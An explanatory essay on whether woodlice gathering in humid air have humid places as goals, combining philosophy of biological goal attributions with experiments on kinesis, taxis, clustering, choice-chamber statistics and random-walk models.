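# Do woodlice that gather in humid places have humid places as goals?

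## What does it mean to ask whether a woodlouse has a goal?

Woodlice are small crustaceans that live on land, usually under stones, bark or dead leaves. Americans know many of them as sowbugs or pillbugs. They breathe through gills that work only when moist, and they lose water easily in dry air. In a common classroom experiment, students put a few woodlice into a closed chamber with dry air in one half and humid air in the other. Most of the animals end up in the humid half.

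Woodlice run about in dry air and slow down or stop in humid air. This difference might be enough to collect them in the humid half, even if none of them steered there. It is natural to say that they seek humid places, but are those places their goals, or only where a simple way of moving leaves them?

The philosopher Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls any statement of the form "the goal of x is y" a "goal attribution", where x is a behaviour, a process or sometimes a whole organism, and y is an endpoint. In the case of behaviour, it makes little difference whether x is the behaviour or the organism. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, then that is also the swallow's goal in flying south. An *outcome* is the state in which a process tends to end, whether or not anything aims at it. A *goal* is an outcome that behaviour is directed at,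 but it is disputed what "directed at" requires.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that woodlice seek humid places could mean any of these:

- Outcome: humid places are where woodlice tend to end up.
- Function: natural selection favoured this way of moving because it got the ancestors of today's woodlice into humid places.
- Goal-directed process: the movement is directed at reaching humid places, whether or not anything inside the animal stands for them.
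- Represented goal: the woodlouse has an inner state that stands for being somewhere humid, and moves as it does because of that state.

The outcome claim is the weakest. The psychologist Albert P. Weiss illustrated it with rain, in a passage that Clark Hull quoted in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937). If every raindrop gets to the ocean one way or another, we could call reaching the ocean the purpose of every drop, but for Weiss this would mean only that virtually every drop does get there. If "seek" means only this, woodlice plainly seek humid places, just as raindrops seek the ocean.

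In *Teleology*, a survey and defence of the idea that there are ends in nature, Matthew Tugby (2024) suggests that even the water cycle might well be a goal-directed system, and that thermostats and house plants arguably are too. Tugby adds that scientists who describe systems as goal-directed do not imply that every such system is a purposeful agent. So philosophers disagree about the line between mere outcomes and goals even in cases that don't involve animals.

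On the standard "selected-effects" account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured the trait. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is pumping, because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive. A function in this sense depends on a trait's history, and many things that have functions could not have goals. Okasha gives the example of a stag's antlers, which are for something but don't do anything that could be aimed at an end.

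When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ, as the philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973. His example was freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that the plankton move in response to light, so Wright took the goal of the movement to be fairly constant light and its function to be a steady supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight. Okasha corrects the biology (the advantage is more likely to be escape from predators) but accepts that a behaviour's function may only be correlated with its goal. Function and goal could also differ in woodlice, since they respond to humid air but presumably benefit from not drying out.

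Calling the movement a goal-directed process describes how it works now, rather than how it evolved. The biologist E. S. Russell, in a passage reproduced in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, held that living things strive towards ends, usually without consciousness and often without any foresight of the end. He admitted that the available words ("effort", "perseverance", "urge") all come from human psychology and invite confusion. An animal can have a goal it never reaches. A salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched still has that stream as its goal even if the stream has dried up. Weiss's raindrop is the opposite case, because it reaches its endpoint without having aimed at anything.

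This also answers an old worry, that explaining behaviour by its goal makes the future cause the present. A stream that no longer exists cannot be causing the salmon to swim upriver. Tugby makes the same point with a knife, which can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. Something in the present or the past must make statements about goals and functions true.

The last claim adds a particular kind of cause inside the animal. A representation is an inner state that stands for some condition, can be wrong about it, and has its effects in the animal because it stands for that condition. It need not be conscious. Okasha notes that cognitive scientists routinely find representations in parts of organisms that have no awareness of anything. He also describes one way representations could produce goal-directed behaviour, in which a system compares its actual state with an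 inner state that represents the goal, then acts to change its actual state. A woodlouse would need something inside it that stands for "humid enough". A mechanism that only makes its legs move faster in dry air would not be sufficient. People also disagree about whether an animal needs such a state to have a goal at all.

### The same insect with and without a goal

The question is difficult partly because biologists and philosophers have used "goal-directed" to mean different things. Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which they attribute goals to organisms.

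One is a mid-twentieth-century debate about how living things in general seem to have purposes. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for a kind of goal-directedness that science could accept, without implying that evolution itself follows a plan. The biologist Ernst Mayr counted as goal-directed the salmon's journey, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and the movement of a bacterium into water with more oxygen. The philosopher Ernest Nagel's standard example was how the human body keeps the water content of its blood steady. Mayr and Nagel disagreed about what made these processes goal-directed, but neither thought that a process needed a mind to be goal-directed.

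Researchers on animal cognition ask the narrower question of whether some animals act because of inner states that resemble beliefs and desires. Their typical example of behaviour that isn't goal-directed is an insect flying towards a light, which they regard as a hardwired instinct. They contrast it with a rat finding its way out of a maze, which may be goal-directed because it seems to take memory, learning and inference.

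Yet Mayr, Nagel and others in the earlier debate would have classed the insect's flight as goal-directed. They differ from the later researchers because the term had changed its meaning, not because either group knew something about insects that the other had overlooked. Mayr had a word for each idea. He used "teleonomic" for most of what organisms do, and "purposive" for behaviour in which the animal mentally represents the goal and acts in order to attain it. He thought purposive behaviour was common among mammals and birds.

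In the third context, evolutionary biologists treat an organism as if it were a rational agent trying to survive and reproduce. They may say that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. They say this to explain why the behaviour evolved, and the explanation can be good even if no rat ever has such a thought. A biologist could similarly say that a woodlouse wants to save water. This comes closest to the function claim, restated with the whole animal as its subject.

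For each context, Okasha asks whether the goal attributions are literally true. If they are not, they might be an anthropomorphic bias that scientists should drop, or a fiction that helps scientists find things out. The answer could differ between contexts. For example, one could hold that the woodlouse's way of moving literally has a function, but that talk of what the woodlouse wants is only a convenient way of working out what that function is.

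We can't settle the woodlouse's case just by looking up how the older debate classed the insect that flies towards a lamp. That insect is at least heading for the lamp, whereas a woodlouse running about in dry air may be heading directly away from the humid half of the chamber.

### Movement with and without a direction

Biologists have a vocabulary for this difference. A *taxis* is movement directed towards or away from a stimulus. A writer at Tufts University gives the example of a person who follows the scent of pizza to the next meal. A *kinesis* is a response in which a stimulus changes how much an animal moves or turns, but not in which direction. The Biology Corner's *Isopod Behavior, or The RollyPolly Lab*, a set of classroom exercises, offers cockroaches that scatter when someone turns on the light. (The example is a little untidy, because cockroaches also move away from light, and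 that part of the response is a taxis.)

Kineses come in two main types. In an *orthokinesis*, the stimulus affects an animal's speed or the share of time it spends moving. For example, drivers slow down in a village, so if traffic is steady there are more cars per mile inside the village than outside it, even if none of the drivers has any interest in the place. In a *klinokinesis*, the stimulus affects the rate of turning. For example, people picking mushrooms with their eyes on the ground turn often where mushrooms are thick and walk straight where there are none, so they stay longer among the mushrooms. A kinesis whose stimulus is humidity is called a *hygrokinesis*.

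A taxis and a kinesis can both leave woodlice in the same half of a chamber, so their final positions alone cannot show which response put them there. Save My Exams' revision guide *Investigating Environmental Factors That Cause Animal Movement* lists this as a limitation of the school experiment when no one watches the woodlice move.

Taxis and kinesis also require different information. In *Basic Model of Purposeful Kinesis*, Gorban and Çabukoǧlu (2018) argue that an animal that can sense conditions only where it stands cannot perform a taxis, because it cannot detect which direction is better. It can only change how it moves according to how good or bad the spot is. They doubt that real animals ever show taxis without any kinesis. Their model animal, which they call a toy, can assess its current location but cannot predict anything, yet they describe its kinesis as "purposeful".

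That adjective need not be a slip. A kinesis is by definition non-directional, but this means only that it has no direction in space, which is different from having no goal. Someone who has dropped a key in a dark field and wanders at random until they tread on it has the goal of finding the key. On most accounts, an iron filing has no goal even when it flies straight to a magnet. So even if the woodlouse's response to humidity is a pure kinesis, it takes a further argument to show that humid places are not its goal. Likewise, finding that the response is a taxis would not be enough to show that they are.

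In practice, people move from one description to the next without noticing. In *Turn Alternation in Woodlice*, a teaching resource for schools, Jerry Lea explains that woodlice in a dry area show more hygrokinesis, and then that an "adaptive response" is to walk in a straight line "to find moisture". The lesson's stated objective is to discover how woodlice "make decisions" about which way to walk. Within a few lines, Lea has described a movement rule, a function, a goal and something very like a represented goal. This does no harm in a classroom, but a student who had shown that woodlice run faster in dry air would have established only the movement rule.

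### Kowalski's louse and Tolman's sowbug

Two writers have used the woodlouse itself to think about goals, and they built opposite animals out of it.

The computer scientist Robert Kowalski did so in draft chapters for a book on logic and thought, later published as *Computational Logic and Human Thinking*. In *The Louse and the Mars Explorer*, he asks the reader to imagine being a wood louse that follows only three rules: move forward if the way is clear, turn right if there is an obstacle, and stop if tired. The louse has no memory and no representation of the world. It acts whenever what it senses matches the conditions of a rule. Kowalski then turns to a robot that looks for life on Mars. The robot has a memory and keeps a map, but for the robot, reporting life to mission control is just another action, like turning right. Finding life is its designers' goal, and their rules achieve it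 as "an emergent property" that the robot knows nothing about.

In a companion chapter, *The Meaning of Life*, Kowalski imagines a designer who decides that the louse should live as long as possible and have as many children as possible. The designer works out from these aims what the louse must do when it is hungry, tired, threatened or ready to mate, and ends up with a longer list of rules like the original ones. The designer does all the reasoning about aims, and the louse can then run on these rules in "a body without a mind".

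Kowalski is interested in people, who can be both louse and designer, acting on instinct but also reflecting on what they are after. Real woodlice had no designer who could hold the goals for them. Kowalski says only that it makes no difference to the louse whether its rules came from evolution or from a Grand Designer. That is true of how the louse behaves, but it leaves open whose goals, if anyone's, the behaviour serves. Kowalski also prints the three rules under the heading "Goals", because that system of logic counts a standing rule of the form "if this, then do that" as a kind of goal. Any animal with a movement rule has a goal in this sense, but none of the four claims above uses the word that way.

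The psychologist Edward Tolman held that one cannot describe behaviour properly without mentioning purposes. In 1939 he published a model animal called the "schematic sowbug", which the roboticists Endo and Arkin describe in *Implementing Tolman's Schematic Sowbug* (2000). An arc of light sensors on the animal's front end detects where a stimulus is, and the animal rotates towards the side with the stronger signal. How strongly it turns depends on a "need", which for food would rise with hunger. How readily it then moves forward depends on a "hypothesis", meaning how firmly it takes the source to be food. Bad experiences with the source weaken the hypothesis until the animal no longer approaches. When Endo and Arkin implemented the model in simulation and on a real robot, it turned to face the stimulus and approached it if the hypothesis was strong enough. Different hypotheses produced different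 paths in otherwise identical conditions.

Kowalski's louse has nothing inside it that could represent anything. Tolman's sowbug has a state that varies with experience, guides movement, and can be wrong about what lies ahead, which are at least some of the marks of a representation. Neither is evidence about the real animal in its chamber, because Kowalski made up the three rules as an illustration and Tolman's sowbug steers by light rather than humidity.

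## What do woodlice do in dry and in humid air?

Woodlice dry out quickly. They lack the layer of wax on the body surface that keeps water in insects and spiders, and they can't close off their breathing organs as insects can. Berridge (1968), in *Osmoregulation in Oniscus asellus*, described the wax layer as the key to insects' and spiders' full adaptation to land. When Berridge kept the common European species *Oniscus asellus* over a drying agent, the animals lost 10 per cent of their body weight per hour and died after three hours.

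Dixie, White and Hassall (2015), in *Effects of microclimate on behavioural and life history traits of terrestrial isopods*, explain that *Porcellio scaber* and its relatives have elaborate branched lungs in their abdominal limbs, which lose less water vapour while taking up oxygen. *Oniscus* lacks well-developed lungs of this kind. *Armadillidium vulgare*, a pillbug that can roll into a ball, generally lives in drier places than either. Most of the experiments below used one of these three species.

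Wright and Machin found that many woodlice can also actively absorb water vapour from the air, though only when humidity is at least 87 to 93 per cent of saturation. They used their measurements to calculate water budgets for hypothetical days and nights, and showed how a day in a saturated shelter can replace the water that an animal loses while foraging at night.

### Speed, rests and turns

The textbook account that woodlice run in dry air and stop in humid air is based in large part on Donald Gunn's *The Humidity Reactions of the Wood Louse* (1937). Gunn found that *Porcellio scaber* was very active in dry air and almost motionless in nearly saturated air. This response, an orthokinesis, could by itself gather the animals in humid air.

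Gunn also found that woodlice turn back from drier air. If humidity affected only their speed, a woodlouse that crossed into drier air would keep going in the same direction, but faster. To turn back, it must detect some difference, perhaps between the air now and the air a moment ago, or between the air at its two antennae. It doesn't need to know where the humid air is, because a woodlouse that turns round just after leaving humid air will usually walk back into it.

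Gunn's woodlice did not react to a humidity gradient if every part of it was at 65 per cent relative humidity or above, which limits what we can say about where they are heading. Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air as a percentage of the most that air could hold at that temperature. The lack of reaction was not due to poor detection of small differences, because in half-saturated air the animals reacted to a difference of 6 per cent. *Some Relative Humidity Reactions of the Wood-Louse, Cylisticus Convexus* (Wilson, 1967) reports that they could even distinguish 50 from 52.5 per cent after a long test.

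So *Porcellio scaber* does not always collect in the most humid air available. Perhaps its behaviour hardly varies with humidity above 65 per cent, or perhaps the animals move so little in such air that they would need much longer than the experiment lasted to collect in the more humid part. Either way, "they get out of dry air" describes the outcome better than "they get to the most humid air".

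Waloff (1941), in *The Mechanisms of Humidity Reactions of Terrestrial Isopods*, measured the movements in more detail. (Isopods are the order of crustaceans that includes woodlice.) Waloff first tried a choice chamber, but the animals kept to its sides. This made it hard to measure how humidity affected turning, because an animal that follows a curved wall turns all the time whatever the humidity. Waloff therefore switched to a tube and recorded speed, turns and rests every 30 seconds for an hour. The temperature was between 14 and 18 °C. Waloff had isolated the animals and starved them for three days, so they were at least roughly alike in hunger and recent company.

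In moist air, all three species moved more slowly and turned more often. The difference was greatest in *Oniscus asellus* and least in *Armadillidium vulgare*. The increase in turning, a klinokinesis, adds to the effect of the slower speed.

The textbook rule covers only speed, so it leaves out a lot even when humidity is all that varies. Humidity affects how fast a woodlouse walks, how long it rests and how often it turns, and the animal reacts separately to crossing into drier air. None of this requires it to sense which direction the humid air is in.

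### Humidity or water loss

Waloff proposed that water loss, rather than humidity itself, controls the movements. The two are hard to separate, because animals lose water faster in drier air. The order of the three species fits the proposal, since *Oniscus* has the poorer lungs and the strongest response. But this is fairly weak support, because three species can differ in many ways unrelated to water.

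Experiments that change how much water the animal has lost provide better evidence. John Cloudsley-Thompson reported in 1956 that the response to humidity becomes stronger as a woodlouse dries out. Wilson found the same in another species, *Cylisticus convexus*. After 45 minutes in a drying jar, animals preferred saturated air to completely dry air more strongly than untreated animals did, and after 60 minutes the preference was stronger still. When Berridge kept *Oniscus* over the drying agent, the animals became more active as they dried, although the air was as dry at the start as it was later. If humidity alone determined activity, the animals' activity should have stayed the same.

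Varying the temperature is another way to separate the effects of humidity and water loss, because warm air dries an animal faster than cool air at the same relative humidity. At 90 per cent humidity, air at 20 °C can take up nearly 50 per cent more additional vapour than air at 14 °C. Dixie and colleagues kept the humidity at 90 per cent, varied the temperature, and measured how tightly woodlice clustered, since clustering helps them save water. Clustering was 64 per cent higher in *Oniscus asellus* and 28 per cent higher in *Porcellio scaber* at an average of 20 °C than at 14 °C. The water-loss hypothesis predicts this increase, although warmth could also affect the animals in other ways.

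"Loss of water" could mean how fast the animal is losing water or how much it has lost so far. Both probably matter. The total lost can't explain why a woodlouse turns back soon after entering drier air, because even over a drying agent *Oniscus* loses only about 0.03 per cent of its weight in ten seconds. The animal must be responding to something that changes faster, such as the humidity itself or the rate of evaporation. But activity also rises over an hour or more in constantly dry air, which a fast signal alone can't explain.

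So the same air can affect the same woodlouse differently depending on how dry the animal is. In this respect, its dryness resembles the "need" in Tolman's schematic sowbug, which changes how strongly the model turns towards a stimulus. But a sponge can be dry too, and a woodlouse's dryness can affect its movement without anything inside the animal standing for "too dry".

### Air that is dry everywhere, and air that is too humid

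Wilson recounts that in 1926 the ecologist W. C. Allee exposed the woodlouse *Cylisticus convexus* to different levels of moisture. On moist filter paper the woodlice moved about slowly and stayed apart, much as they do in their normal habitat. On dry filter paper they bunched together. When both the paper and the air were very dry, they all ran about frantically until they died.

The animals in that last group ran even though they had no humid place to reach. A mechanism that turns dryness into running could explain this, but so could a search for humid air, because a searching animal has no way of knowing that there isn't any. The salmon whose home stream has dried up also keeps swimming. Allee's observation does show that the running doesn't need a humid place to trigger it, and that it can continue to the end without helping the animal.

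Wilson later tested the same species in two clear plastic cylinders, each 4 inches across, joined by a small doorway. Pumps supplied each cylinder with air of a chosen humidity. Wilson put four woodlice in each cylinder, counted them every minute, usually for 40 minutes, and swapped the two air supplies every ten minutes. The tests ran in the dark, apart from five seconds of dim light for each count.

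The animals always left completely dry air. When Wilson swapped completely dry air with air at 52 per cent humidity, nearly all of them moved to the cylinder with the more humid air within one to three minutes. But they also strongly preferred 52 per cent to 100 per cent. They showed no clear preference between 52 and 75 per cent, and Wilson concluded that the optimum for this species probably lies in that range.

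Their movements fitted these preferences. They ran frantically in completely dry air, moved slowly at 52 and 75 per cent humidity, and became restless again at 91 to 100 per cent, though less so than in dry air. *Cylisticus* is therefore least active at a middling humidity and becomes more active as the air gets either drier or more humid.

This study was small, with eight animals per test and two or three runs of each test. Its result also seems to conflict with Allee's report that the same species was calm on moist paper. But moist paper differs from saturated air, and the two sets of animals may have held different amounts of water. Woodlice could still plausibly have too much moisture as well as too little, since some of the places where they live can flood. Where woodlice do avoid very humid air, "humid places" is not an accurate name for the outcome.

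### Steering by light

Woodlice can steer. In *The Role of Random Movements in the Orientation of Porcellio Scaber*, Torrey and Hays let *Porcellio scaber* walk across a black table top and held a light bulb behind the animal. By moving the bulb to one side or the other, they could guide the woodlouse in circles and spirals, and they compared its precision to that of a boat answering the helm.

They were testing an idea that the biologist S. J. Holmes proposed in 1905 about earthworms, leeches and fly larvae. Holmes thought these animals make random movements and continue the ones that happen to take them away from light. If woodlice did the same, their first turn after a light came on would be as likely to be towards it as away from it.

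Torrey and Hays placed a lamp in front of a woodlouse, slightly to one side, and recorded which way it first turned. In one individual's 24 trials with the lamp 15 or 20 degrees to the side, the first turn was always away from the lamp. In another 22 trials, with the lamp 5 or 10 degrees to the side, it was towards the lamp six times. When the animal turned towards the lamp, it kept turning the same way until it was heading away from the light.

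They also found out how the steering works by covering the animals' eyes with a mixture of charcoal and glue. A woodlouse with one eye covered reacted only to light from the side of the uncovered eye, and one with both eyes covered did not react to light from any direction. The two eyes sit far apart on the head, so light from one side affects them unequally, and the animal turns away from the side with the stronger stimulation. This turning is a taxis in the full sense. Light also has non-directional effects. It can set a resting woodlouse walking, and a sudden change in brightness can stop a walking one.

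In nature, a woodlouse that moves away from light often ends up under a stone or a log, where the air is usually damp. It can therefore reach a humid place by steering in response to light rather than humidity. If one side of a chamber is both darker and damper, an experimenter can't tell whether the darkness or the humidity brought the animals there.

A woodlouse's response to light also depends on how much water is in its body. Cloudsley-Thompson found that *Oniscus asellus*, which normally moves away from light, tends to move towards it after drying out. This reversal could save a woodlouse whose hiding place has dried up, because the animal can then cross open ground by day and may find another damp shelter. If it always avoided light, it would have to stay under its dry stone until nightfall. Henke reported in 1930 that warmth can have a similar effect on *Armadillidium vulgare*.

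Drying therefore changes at least two responses that work in different ways. It strengthens the response to humidity and reverses the direction the animal steers by light. Both changes make a dried-out woodlouse more likely to end up somewhere damp. A rule that only relates speed to humidity could not include either change.

### Left, right, left

A woodlouse that has just had to turn left tends to turn right at the next opportunity, and then left again. This habit, called turn alternation, keeps its overall path fairly straight even when it meets many obstacles. Kowalski's imaginary louse, which turns right at every obstacle, could easily end up going in circles. Each turn depends on the one before it, so the animal carries some trace of its last turn, though the trace could be very simple. Ďurajková, Hladký and Tuf (2022), in *Higher temperature and substrate vibrations as stress factors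 for terrestrial isopods*, say that an internal reaction to leg movement probably causes turn alternation. The legs on the outside of a bend travel further than those on the inside, which might leave a difference between the two sides of the body.

Hughes suggested in 1967 that turn alternation helps woodlice get away from bad conditions. *Porcellio scaber* alternates more after touching a spider that preys on woodlice than after touching a housefly or a piece of cotton wool, according to *Increased Turn Alternation by Woodlice (Porcellio scaber)*. If dry air has the same effect, as Hughes's hypothesis implies, then woodlice in dry air would run faster and also get further from where they started for each centimetre they run.

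But bad conditions don't always have this effect. Ďurajková and colleagues sent 280 *Porcellio scaber* through a small maze with three turns. They scored each animal from 1 (alternated throughout) to 3 (turned the same way every time). An animal turning at random would average just under 2. The woodlice averaged 1.52 at 18 to 24 °C but 1.92 at 27 to 31 °C, so in the heat they alternated little more than chance would predict. In the heat they also took 58 seconds to get through instead of 25, and changed their minds about a turn more than four times as often. The researchers had expected heat to make the animals alternate more.

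### Other woodlice

In dry air, groups of woodlice huddle. Dixie and colleagues report that an isolated woodlouse can lose water three times as fast as one in a cluster, because a cluster creates a shell of more humid air around itself. Woodlice that huddle are therefore making a humid place instead of finding one.

Dixie and colleagues measured clustering by putting ten animals at a time in a dish, leaving them for 20 minutes at a fixed humidity between 50 and 90 per cent, and counting how many were in each of eight equal sectors. When humidity fell by about 25 percentage points, their index of clustering rose by 128 per cent in *Oniscus asellus* and by 99 per cent in *Porcellio dilatatus*, a relative of *P. scaber*. This is close to the opposite of what the simple speed rule predicts, which is that animals in drier air will spread out and keep moving.

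The most likely explanation is that touching other woodlice can stop an animal that dry air would otherwise keep moving, at least when the air isn't too dry. Allee's animals bunched together on dry paper and ran only when both the air and the paper were very dry. Dixie and colleagues saw a similar switch when they raised the temperature. *Porcellio scaber* clustered most at 19 °C, and the warmer the dish, the more animals walked rapidly about and climbed the walls. *Interspecific variation in responses to microclimate by terrestrial isopods* (Hassall, Moss and colleagues, 2018) found that clustering and sheltering both vary between species.

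Woodlice cluster even when their surroundings give them no reason to prefer one spot. Devigne, Broly and Deneubourg (2011), in *Individual Preferences and Social Interactions Determine the Aggregation of Woodlice*, released 40 *Porcellio scaber* at a time in a round arena 19 centimetres across and filmed them for 45 minutes. In 60 trials the arena was bare and either evenly lit or dark. At the end more than 90 per cent of the animals were within 1.5 centimetres of the edge, which shows how strongly woodlice are drawn to contact with surfaces. In 58 of the 60 trials they formed at least one stable cluster rather than spreading evenly around the edge, and more than half of them were usually in the largest cluster.

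In a further 90 trials, the arena contained two small glass shelters, which the researchers darkened with layers of red filter. The animals' choices were as follows:

| Shelters on offer | Trials | Trials in which the animals clearly favoured one shelter | Of these, trials in which they favoured the darker one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or one filter | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| One filter or two filters | 36 | 33 | 16 |
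| Two filters or two filters | 30 | 21 | Neither was darker |

In the last row, the woodlice split unevenly enough to count as a clear choice in 21 of 30 trials. If each woodlouse had picked a shelter independently, chance would have produced such a split in about one trial in twenty. The two shelters were the same, and across all the trials the animals favoured the left and the right about equally. The uneven splits arose because woodlice tended to settle where others already were, so a small early lead became a large one.

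The middle row shows the same effect overriding a difference in darkness between the shelters. The animals nearly always gathered under one of the two shelters, but under the darker one only about half the time. In three of the 90 trials, the main cluster formed outside both shelters, in the light.

In *Aggregation in woodlice*, Broly, Mullier and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with identical shelters and groups of 40 to 100 animals. The woodlice clearly favoured one shelter in 77 per cent of 87 trials, and on average that shelter held the most animals within three minutes. This time no large cluster formed in the open, and nearly 90 per cent of the animals were under a shelter by the end. The cluster under the favoured shelter stopped growing at about 70 animals. Broly and colleagues suggest that the shelter may have been full, or that beyond this size an extra neighbour no longer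 reduces water loss.

None of these trials gave the animals a choice between dry and humid air, so they don't measure how strongly company attracts woodlice compared with humidity. They do show that a crowd of woodlice in one place is poor evidence that the place itself is better than the alternatives.

Some woodlice huddle even when they are not short of water. Ďurajková and colleagues kept groups of 30 *Porcellio scaber* in boxes with thoroughly wet plaster. At the lower temperature, between 23 and 26 of them were touching another woodlouse throughout the two hours. Allee's *Cylisticus*, however, stayed apart on moist paper.

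### What a choice chamber cannot show

Practical Biology, a collection of school laboratory exercises, explains how to analyse the classroom experiment. Students start from the hypothesis that woodlice have an equal preference for damp and dry areas, which predicts a 50:50 split. After a fixed time, they count the animals on each side and use a chi-squared test to judge whether the counts differ from that prediction by more than chance would allow. If the counts do differ by that much, the students may conclude that woodlice have a preference.

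If nine out of ten woodlice are on the damp side, the test takes the difference between each side's count and the expected five, squares it, and divides by five. Adding the results for the two sides gives 16/5 + 16/5 = 6.4. Anything above 3.84 counts as significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the students would report a preference for damp air.

But the test assumes that each woodlouse chooses independently, which is false if woodlice follow one another. If ten woodlice always settled together, they would provide no more evidence than one coin toss, and the test would find a "significant" preference every time, even in a chamber with two identical halves. Devigne, Broly and their colleagues came close to this result with real animals. The problem may well be smaller in small groups. When Wilson gave eight *Cylisticus* the same air on both sides, the busier side never averaged more than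 1.22 times as many animals as the other over a test. Students could avoid the problem by testing woodlice one at a time, or by running many separate groups and treating each group as one result.

Even a result that passes a proper test doesn't show which response produced it. The animals may have reacted to humidity in any of several ways, steered away from light that happened to fall on the dry side, or bumped into a few that had already stopped on the damp side. A final count is also the same whether nine animals have sat still for half an hour or are just passing through.

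## How can simple movement rules gather animals in humid places?

An animal that moves slowly in humid air and fast in dry air will spend most of its time in humid air, even if it never steers.

In a simple model, walkers move along a narrow channel that is closed at both ends, with dry air in the left half and humid air in the right. They move in straight lines, reverse at random moments, turn back immediately at the end walls, and ignore each other. After a long time, the share of walkers in each part of the channel settles to a steady value. Mathematicians call this pattern the *stationary distribution*.

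Donald Gunn and Gottfried Fraenkel made the vocabulary of kineses standard in their 1940 textbook *The Orientation of Animals*, but most of the mathematics came later. According to *Derivation of the bacterial run-and-tumble kinetic model* (2023), C. S. Patlak linked the movements of whole populations to the turns of individual organisms in 1953. Physicists have since worked out many cases for swimming bacteria. Cates (2012) reviews these results in *Diffusive transport without detailed balance in motile bacteria*, and the equations for movement along a line also apply to an idealised woodlouse.

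### Slow walkers pile up

Let v(x) be a walker's speed at position x, and suppose it depends only on the humidity there. Let R(x) and L(x) be the numbers of right-moving and left-moving walkers per millimetre. In one second, v × R walkers pass a given point going right and v × L pass it going left. Once the pattern has settled:

1. The two flows must be equal at every point, or walkers would still be building up on one side of it. So R = L everywhere.
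2. The rightward flow can change along the channel only if walkers reverse. If each walker reverses r times per second on average, then r × R right-movers per millimetre become left-movers each second, and r × L left-movers become right-movers. Since R = L, these cancel.
3. So v × R is the same everywhere. The total density is R + L, or 2R, so it is proportional to 1/v(x).

Suppose walkers move at 10 mm/s in the dry half and 2 mm/s in the humid half. These speeds are made up for illustration. Density is inversely proportional to speed, so it is five times as high in the humid half. Since the halves are equally long, five walkers in six, or 83 per cent, are in the humid half.

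Walkers keep leaving the humid half. Suppose each half is 100 mm long, with 10 walkers in the dry half and 50 in the humid half. The dry half has 0.1 walkers per millimetre, and half of them are heading for the border at 10 mm/s, so on average one leaves every two seconds. The humid half has 0.5 walkers per millimetre, and half of them are heading for the border at 2 mm/s, so one leaves every two seconds there too. The humid half stays more crowded because an average visit there lasts 100 seconds, compared with 20 seconds in the dry half.

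If the 60 walkers had started evenly spread, at first five times as many would have crossed into the humid half as out of it. This is only because the walkers in the dry half reach the border sooner.

In the long run, a walker will spend 83 per cent of its time in the humid half, even though nothing draws it there. A walker that starts on the border is equally likely to set off in either direction. If it doesn't turn, after one second it will be either 10 mm into the dry half or 2 mm into the humid half, so on average it will have moved 4 mm towards the dry end.

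Codling, Plank and Benhamou (2008), in *Random walk models in biology*, say that a rule of this kind results in "an effective directional bias" towards areas where the walker moves less, although at any moment it is equally likely to move in any direction. The bias is a term in the equation for the population and does not describe a preference in any individual walker.

### Walkers that rest

Woodlice also rest, especially in humid air. Suppose that walkers move at the same speed everywhere, but spend 90 per cent of their time moving in dry air and only 15 per cent in humid air. Only moving walkers cross the border, and the argument above shows that these are spread evenly. The density of all walkers in each half is the density of moving walkers divided by the share of time walkers spend moving there. The ratio of the dry density to the humid density is therefore 1/0.90 to 1/0.15, or 1:6,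 which puts 86 per cent of the walkers in the humid half.

With 70 walkers, 10 would be in the dry half and 60 in the humid half. Nine would be moving in each half, so the halves would differ only in the number of walkers at rest.

If walkers both slow down and rest more in the humid half, the two effects multiply. For example, if they walk at 10 mm/s and move 90 per cent of the time in the dry half, but walk at 2 mm/s and move 15 per cent of the time in the humid half, their average speed is 30 times lower in the humid half, which will hold 97 per cent of them. Ordinary differences in activity are therefore enough to gather almost all the animals in the humid half.

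In the extreme case, walkers stop in humid air and never start again. Every walker ends up in the humid half and none leave, so arrivals and departures no longer balance. A real woodlouse that hardly moves in humid air would be close to this case during a short experiment.

### Turning more often does not gather anyone

In the ideal model, the extra turning Waloff saw in moist air does not add to the crowd, although a walker that keeps turning covers less ground. The reversal rate r cancelled in step 2, and it would still have cancelled if r had been ten times higher in the humid half. Walkers that remember nothing and move at the same speed everywhere end up evenly spread, even if they turn more often in humid air.

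In *An invariance property of diffusive random walks*, Blanco and Fournier (2019) explain how this can happen. They consider insects that wander across a flat surface with a circle drawn on it. Between entering the circle and leaving it, an insect walks an average distance of π times the circle's area divided by its perimeter, however often it turns. For a circle of radius 50 mm, this is about 79 mm. In their simulations, the average was the same for an ant that goes 5 mm between turns and a cockroach that goes 50 mm.

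Frequent turning has two opposite effects, which cancel exactly. When insects turn often, most of them leave the circle soon after entering it, close to where they came in. But the few that get well inside take a long time to get out.

The same is true in the channel. Suppose that a humid strip 100 mm wide lies in the middle of a longer channel, and that walkers move at 5 mm/s everywhere. A walker that enters the strip stays for 20 seconds on average, whether it reverses every ten seconds or every second. A walker that starts in the middle of the strip, however, takes an average of 20 seconds to leave if it reverses every ten seconds, and 110 seconds if it reverses every second.

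So turning more often can still help walkers that are already in a good spot, like the mushroom pickers. Codling and colleagues describe this sort of turning as a way of exploiting patches. They say it can also cause a slight drift along a gradient. In one model, this drift explained how mice get home, but they say it is so weak that most of the animals get lost.

Walkers can drift slightly and still spread evenly in the long run. When walkers are released at one point in the channel, their average position shifts towards the side where they turn less, because their runs carry them further there. An animal that turns more in moist air would therefore drift towards the dry end.

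The rate at which animals spread out does not by itself determine where they gather. Cates gives this rate, for movement on a line, as the square of the speed divided by the turning rate, so halving the speed and turning four times as often both cut it to a quarter. But halving the speed in one half of the chamber doubles the density there, while turning four times as often there leaves the density unchanged.

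Experiments with bacteria have tested part of this. *Invariance properties of bacterial random walks in complex structures* (2019) reports how long swimming bacteria stayed inside tiny artificial structures containing different numbers of obstacles. The obstacles forced the bacteria to change direction, but their average stay depended only on the ratio of the structure's volume to its surface area and on the average of 1/speed.

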